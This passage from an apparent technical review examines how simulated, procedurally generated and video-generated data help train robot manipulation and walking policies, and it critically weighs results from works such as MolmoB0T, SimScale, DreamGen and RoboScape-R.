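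The group removed the real demonstrations with the object in the middle of the workspace, then tested the robots with the object there. The simulated demonstrations still covered the whole area, so the test positions were missing only from the real data. The test shows that simulation can fill a gap in real coverage, which is valuable in practice, but not how the policy handles positions missing from both datasets.

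The mixing ratio α had a large effect. In the humanoid's cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the best α was 0.99, and raising it further cut success from 95% to as low as 60%. At α = 0.5, training draws each real demonstration 50 times as often as each simulated one, and the policy may overfit to the 20 real ones. At 0.99, it draws each simulated demonstration about twice as often as each real one. At 0.999, it draws each simulated demonstration about 20 times as often, and the real data has hardly any influence.

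Camera position also mattered. When the simulated images came from the simulator's default camera instead of one placed roughly like the real camera, success fell from 67% to 56% on the arm and from 95% to 70% on the humanoid. Even these lower rates were higher than with real data alone, so the simulation does not have to match reality closely to help, though a closer match helps more.

### Training in simulation alone

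A policy trained on varied enough simulated data may not need real demonstrations. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes policies trained on 1.7 million simulated trajectories that motion-planning programs produced in procedurally generated houses. The simulator varied the lighting, textures, camera positions, friction, inertia and joint damping. In 120 real trials of moving objects on a tabletop, across four settings, the main policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, while π₀.₅, a VLA trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

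The paper's figures suggest that the network's design contributed more to the gap than the data did, although the paper attributes the gap to the data. A network with the same architecture as π₀, trained on the same simulated data as the main policy, succeeded in 46.5% of attempts, 7 points above π₀.₅ and 33 points below the main policy. Still, training on the simulated data worked at least as well as training on a very large collection of real data, and the π₀-style network clearly beat the original π₀, which was trained on data from real robots.

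The developers then varied one property of the data at a time for the task of picking up an object:

- Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved success in simulation and on the real robot.
- Increasing the object categories from 10 to 100 helped in simulation, but on the real robot the benefit soon levelled off.
- Increasing the number of houses had little effect in either.

The last result seems to conflict with the power laws that Lin's group found for real environments. But even the smallest dataset may have had enough visual variety, because each simulated house has several rooms, lighting and textures vary within a house, and the developers kept the pretrained vision network frozen. The real-robot test was also small. With 30 attempts per policy, two success rates must differ by roughly 25 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

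Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SimScale*, concentrated on the shapes of objects. Their system needs one human demonstration per task, recorded in simulation:

1. An AI agent searches the internet for pictures of an object such as a mug and writes a program that generates mugs. The program's settings include the height of the body, the width of the base relative to the rim, and the shape of the handle.
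2. Two other agents check the results. One looks for common designs that the program cannot produce, and the other looks for faults such as a detached handle.
3. An agent divides the human demonstration into key moments and writes a script that repeats them with a motion planner. Other agents adapt the script to each generated object.
4. A successor to MimicGen varies the positions of the objects and keeps only the successful attempts.

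The tests covered three tasks for a two-armed robot: putting a pot on a cooktop, hanging a mug on a stand and putting a charger in a drawer. Each task had five sets of real objects, none of which appeared in training. With 10 generated objects and 1,000 trajectories per task, the average score was 57.6%. With 160 objects and 16,000 trajectories, it exceeded 96% on every task. This is strong evidence of transfer to new objects and from simulation to reality, though not to new tasks. The effect of more varied objects can't be separated from the effect of more data, because every object came with 100 trajectories.

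A comparison of object sources is more informative about variety, because most of the sources supplied 40 objects and the same number of trajectories. Objects that GPT-6-Astra designed one by one varied more, by a statistical measure, than those from the mug program and its counterparts, but policies trained on the GPT-6-Astra objects did much worse with real objects. Many of the designs were implausible, such as mugs with irregular bodies. In terms of the coverage ratio, implausible mugs take up part of the data without bringing it closer to any mug the robot will encounter.

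The quality of the movements mattered as well. GPT-6-Astra also wrote programs that solved the tasks in simulation over 95% of the time, but policies trained to imitate these programs failed almost entirely on the real robot. The programs paused and changed speed unpredictably, which probably harms imitation for the same reason as the speed differences between demonstrators that Shi's group corrected. They also often approached an object while the camera on the robot's wrist couldn't see it. A program can read the object's position from the simulator, but the policy has only images. The human demonstrator had moved one arm so that its camera could see the mug stand before hanging the mug. Dai and colleagues preserved that step, although it involves no contact and doesn't contribute to success in the simulator.

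### Demonstrations from generated video

Physics simulators handle liquids and cloth badly, and someone has to build each scene. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used a video generator instead:

1. They fine-tuned a generator, pretrained on internet video, on recordings of the target robot, so that it learned how the robot looks and moves.
2. They gave it a photograph of a scene and an instruction, and it produced a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.
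3. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, estimated which actions would lead from one frame to the next.
4. A policy learned to imitate the videos with these estimated actions.

The main tests used 2,884 recorded demonstrations of a humanoid picking up and placing objects, all in one laboratory. The group then generated 50 videos for each of 14 behaviours not in the recordings, such as opening a laptop or ironing a shirt. A policy trained on the pick-and-place recordings scored 11.2% on these behaviours, and one trained on the generated videos scored 43.2%. In new environments, the average score over 13 tasks rose from 0% to 28.5%.

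Some tasks give partial credit, for example half a point for picking up the bottle in a pouring task, so the scores overstate how often the robot finished. But partial credit does not explain the improvement. On the eight behaviours where the original policy scored 0, the new one averaged 42%.

These tests hold out real robot data, but the policy has already trained on generated videos of the requested behaviour. For the new environments, those videos started from photographs taken there. The transfer came from the video generator's knowledge, presumably learned from many clips of people pouring and ironing. A robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen would need new photographs, new videos and further training before it could benefit.

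Jang and colleagues also mixed generated videos with small numbers of real demonstrations of familiar tasks, including folding towels, wiping up liquid and scooping sweets. The average success rate rose from 37% to 46.4% on a humanoid, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm and from 21% to 45.5% on a cheaper arm. The method takes a lot of computation. Generating 240,000 samples for one simulated benchmark took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of one processor's time per sample.

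A generated video can look convincing and still be physically wrong. *RoboDream* (2026) warns that generating the robot and the scene together can give the robot an inconsistent shape or joints that move in impossible ways. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) describes a system that replays the estimated actions in a physics simulator and discards inconsistent trajectories. This should remove many errors, but only for events the simulator can reproduce, so it would be less useful for folding towels.

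Filtering does not guarantee coverage either. In *V-Dreamer* (2026), a policy trained on 500 synthesised trajectories succeeded in only 3.46% of attempts with unseen mugs in simulation, which the paper attributes to poor coverage. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), by contrast, the model predicts the video and the robot's actions together and serves as the policy, so there is no separate dataset of generated demonstrations.

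### Practising inside a world model

Like GenRL, *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy by trial and error inside a world model. The policy chooses an action, and one network predicts the next camera image. Another network generates an image of the finished task from the instruction. The reward is based on how similar the predicted image is to this goal image, with a bonus when the first network classifies the task as complete, so nobody has to write a reward function for each task.

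The group recorded over 300,000 trajectories of four tasks in a physics simulator and trained the world model on 80% of the scenes. It then trained policies with PPO, either in the simulator with a hand-written reward or inside the world model, and tested all the policies in the simulator. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

| Policy and training environment | Familiar scenes | Unseen scenes |
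|---|---|---|
| Small network, simulator | 83.8% | 26.5% |
| Small network, world model | 84.7% | 71.2% |
| OpenVLA, simulator | 93.0% | 57.2% |
| OpenVLA, world model | 95.0% | 87.4% |

The two kinds of training gave almost equal results in familiar scenes but very different results in unseen ones. The paper's average improvement of 37.5% is in percentage points, since it is the mean of the gains in unseen scenes, 44.7 and 30.2 points.

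But the comparison also changes the number of environments, since the policies in the simulator trained in one and those in the world model trained in many. Tang and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to this variety. A simulator can also supply many scenes, and a policy trained there on as many scenes as the world model provided might do equally well, but the comparison did not include one.

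It is also unclear how new the test scenes were, because the main text describes unseen objects as well as new combinations of familiar objects and containers, whereas the appendix describes only new combinations. The world model learned from the same simulator used for the test, so the results do not show whether the policies would work on a real robot. The generated images stay reliable for about 300 frames, or 12 seconds, which rules out longer tasks such as folding clothes.

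### Randomised physics for walking robots

For walking robots, the usual way to get from simulation to reality is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings so that the real world is likely to fall within the range. If μ stands for the physical settings and p(μ) for the distribution that the researchers choose, training looks for the policy with the highest average return over all of them:

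$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p(\mu)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi,\,\mu}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

The inner average is over trajectories τ that the policy produces under the settings μ. For a four-legged robot, the simulator might set μ at the start of each episode by drawing a floor friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and a load between 0 and 5 kg.

Averaging tends to make a policy cautious. Suppose half the floors are slippery. A fast gait scores 100 on a dry floor and 10 on a slippery one, while a careful gait scores 75 and 65. The fast gait averages 55 and the careful one 70, so training favours the careful gait, although it scores 25 points less on every dry floor. A policy that could tell the floors apart would average 82.5. Ghosh and colleagues described the same problem, in which an agent has to act without knowing which environment it is in.

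A policy with a memory can partly solve this problem, because it can infer that a floor is slippery from a foot that has just slid. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained such policies under randomised physics for an arm that pushes an object, and the policies worked on the real arm. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) applied a related idea to a four-legged robot in *RMA*. They first trained a policy that received a compressed description of the simulator's true physics. They then trained a second network to estimate this description from the robot's recent states and actions, which are also available outside the simulator. After training only in simulation, the robot walked on sand, pebbles, stairs and long grass.

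Randomisation widens coverage only along the dimensions the researchers vary. A real floor with a friction of 0.2 would fall outside the range in the example. The researchers could extend the range, but the policy might then become even more cautious.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) combines walking and manipulation on a real humanoid and compares simulated demonstrations with real ones. Average success over three tasks was 46.7% with 100 real demonstrations per task, 43.3% with 100 simulated ones, and 66.7% with 800 simulated ones. In this comparison, simulated demonstrations were almost as effective as the same number of real ones, and their advantage came from being able to produce more of them.

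The group also changed the robot's starting position, where it had to pick up and put down objects, and the pairing of object and goal. The policy trained on real demonstrations averaged only 23.0% in these settings, and the policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations did better under every type of change. The simulated data had more demonstrations and wider coverage, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more.

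In *LAPP* (2025), Jian, Wei and colleagues applied preference learning to legged robots. They had a language model compare simulated trajectories, then used its labels to train a preference predictor that guides the policy during reinforcement learning. Their four-legged robots learned particular gaits and backflips. The method improved learning speed, final performance and gait control, but mainly for behaviour the robots had practised, so these results are weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar terrain.

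When the simulator's physics are randomised, the teacher should compare segments from the whole range of settings. If the teacher compared only segments from dry floors, the reward model might penalise the short, careful steps that a slippery floor requires.

### Which gaps simulators cover

Randomisation suits locomotion partly because the differences between simulation and reality are easy to list. Many walking policies rely on joint angles and body tilt, without a camera, so the important unknowns are quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength. A simulator can vary each of these with a single number. The feet also touch the ground in only a few places, so there are few contacts to simulate.

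In manipulation, appearance and shape matter as well. Policies trained only on simulated images have worked with real cameras, which suggests that simulators now reproduce appearance better than many researchers expected. Both *SimScale* and *MolmoB0T* varied lighting and textures widely and used pretrained vision networks. Shape requires more care, as the failures with implausible objects showed.

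Contact remains an obstacle to transfer. *MolmoB0T* also trained a two-armed mobile robot to open doors. In simulation, the specialist policy succeeded in 77.7% of attempts. On three real doors, it grasped the handle in 4 of 9 attempts and opened the door in 2. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only nine real attempts and hardware faults caused some of the failures. But pulling a door open requires a precise grip and several seconds of coordinated movement, and small errors in the simulated forces can add up.

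The developers left out deformable objects and tasks that depend heavily on contact because they couldn't simulate them accurately enough. Maddukuri and colleagues list liquids and deformable objects as limits of co-training for the same reason. Most of the strong results for simulated data therefore come from rigid objects, and success with mugs and pots is only weak evidence that the same methods would work with towels. Generated video covers some of the tasks that are hard to simulate, but the improvements on those tasks were smaller and the final success rates were still below 50%.

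### Gains from data with no robot in it

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, trained a network on millions of random mathematical control problems and no robot data. In one kind of problem, the state changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + b_a + \varepsilon$$

where A makes the state decay slowly, b<sub>a</sub> is the push from action a and ε is a little noise. With a single number as the state, x = 2, A = 0.95 and a push of 0.3, the next state is about 2.2. The state moves smoothly from step to step, as a robot's joints do.

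After training, the network receives about 1,000 examples of states and actions from a new task and, without changing its weights, predicts the actions in other states from that task. It was compared with an identical network trained on three simulated tasks for groups of moving robots. Each step had nine possible actions, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Test tasks | Trained on random control problems | Trained on three simulated robot tasks |
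|---|---|---|
| The three tasks that the second network had seen | 55% | 83% |
| Tasks new to both networks | 61% | 27% |

The figures measure how often each network predicted the recorded action, not how often a robot completed a task. A network that predicts 61% of actions correctly could still fail every attempt, because mistakes compound when it acts on its own predictions. Also, one network was trained on only three tasks and the other on millions of different problems. The advantage on new tasks may therefore come from the variety of the training data, and a network trained on many more robot tasks might have done better.

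On data from real robots, the network chose among 64 actions and was right 17% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. It did worst on a four-legged robot, at 11.5%. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also found that the benefit of pretraining could disappear with further training. On some datasets, a network trained from scratch overtook the pretrained one after as few as 1,000 to 5,000 examples. They caution that their networks were small and that larger ones might behave differently.

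An earlier experiment gives reason to interpret such gains cautiously. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) pretrained a Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past states, past actions and a desired return. The pretraining sequences came from a Markov chain, a process that jumps between numbered states with fixed probabilities. These probabilities were random, so the sequences had nothing to do with robots. The network then learned from stored trajectories of four simulated walking and running bodies. The paper repeated the experiment with CQL, using random sequences that also included actions.

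| Pretraining | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 78.0 |
| Text from Wikipedia | 69.9 | – |
| Independent random data | 71.3 | 83.7 |
| Random sequences with structure | 73.6 | 84.9 |

The scores are averages over 12 datasets, with 20 runs each, on the training tasks. Even pretraining on random data in which each item was independent of the one before produced 61% of the full gain for the Decision Transformer and 83% for CQL. The researchers doubt that the networks learned any useful features from such data and suspect that pretraining made the later optimisation smoother.

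So a gain from synthetic data need not come from realistic content. Realism probably did matter for DreamGen's new behaviours, because a robot could hardly have learned to open a laptop from random data. It may matter less when synthetic data makes an agent somewhat better at a task that it already practises on real data, as PRIDE's generated transitions did. A useful control would be to pretrain the agent briefly on random data in the same format as the generated data, and then train it on real experience alone. If most of the gain remained, the realism of the generated transitions could not have produced it.
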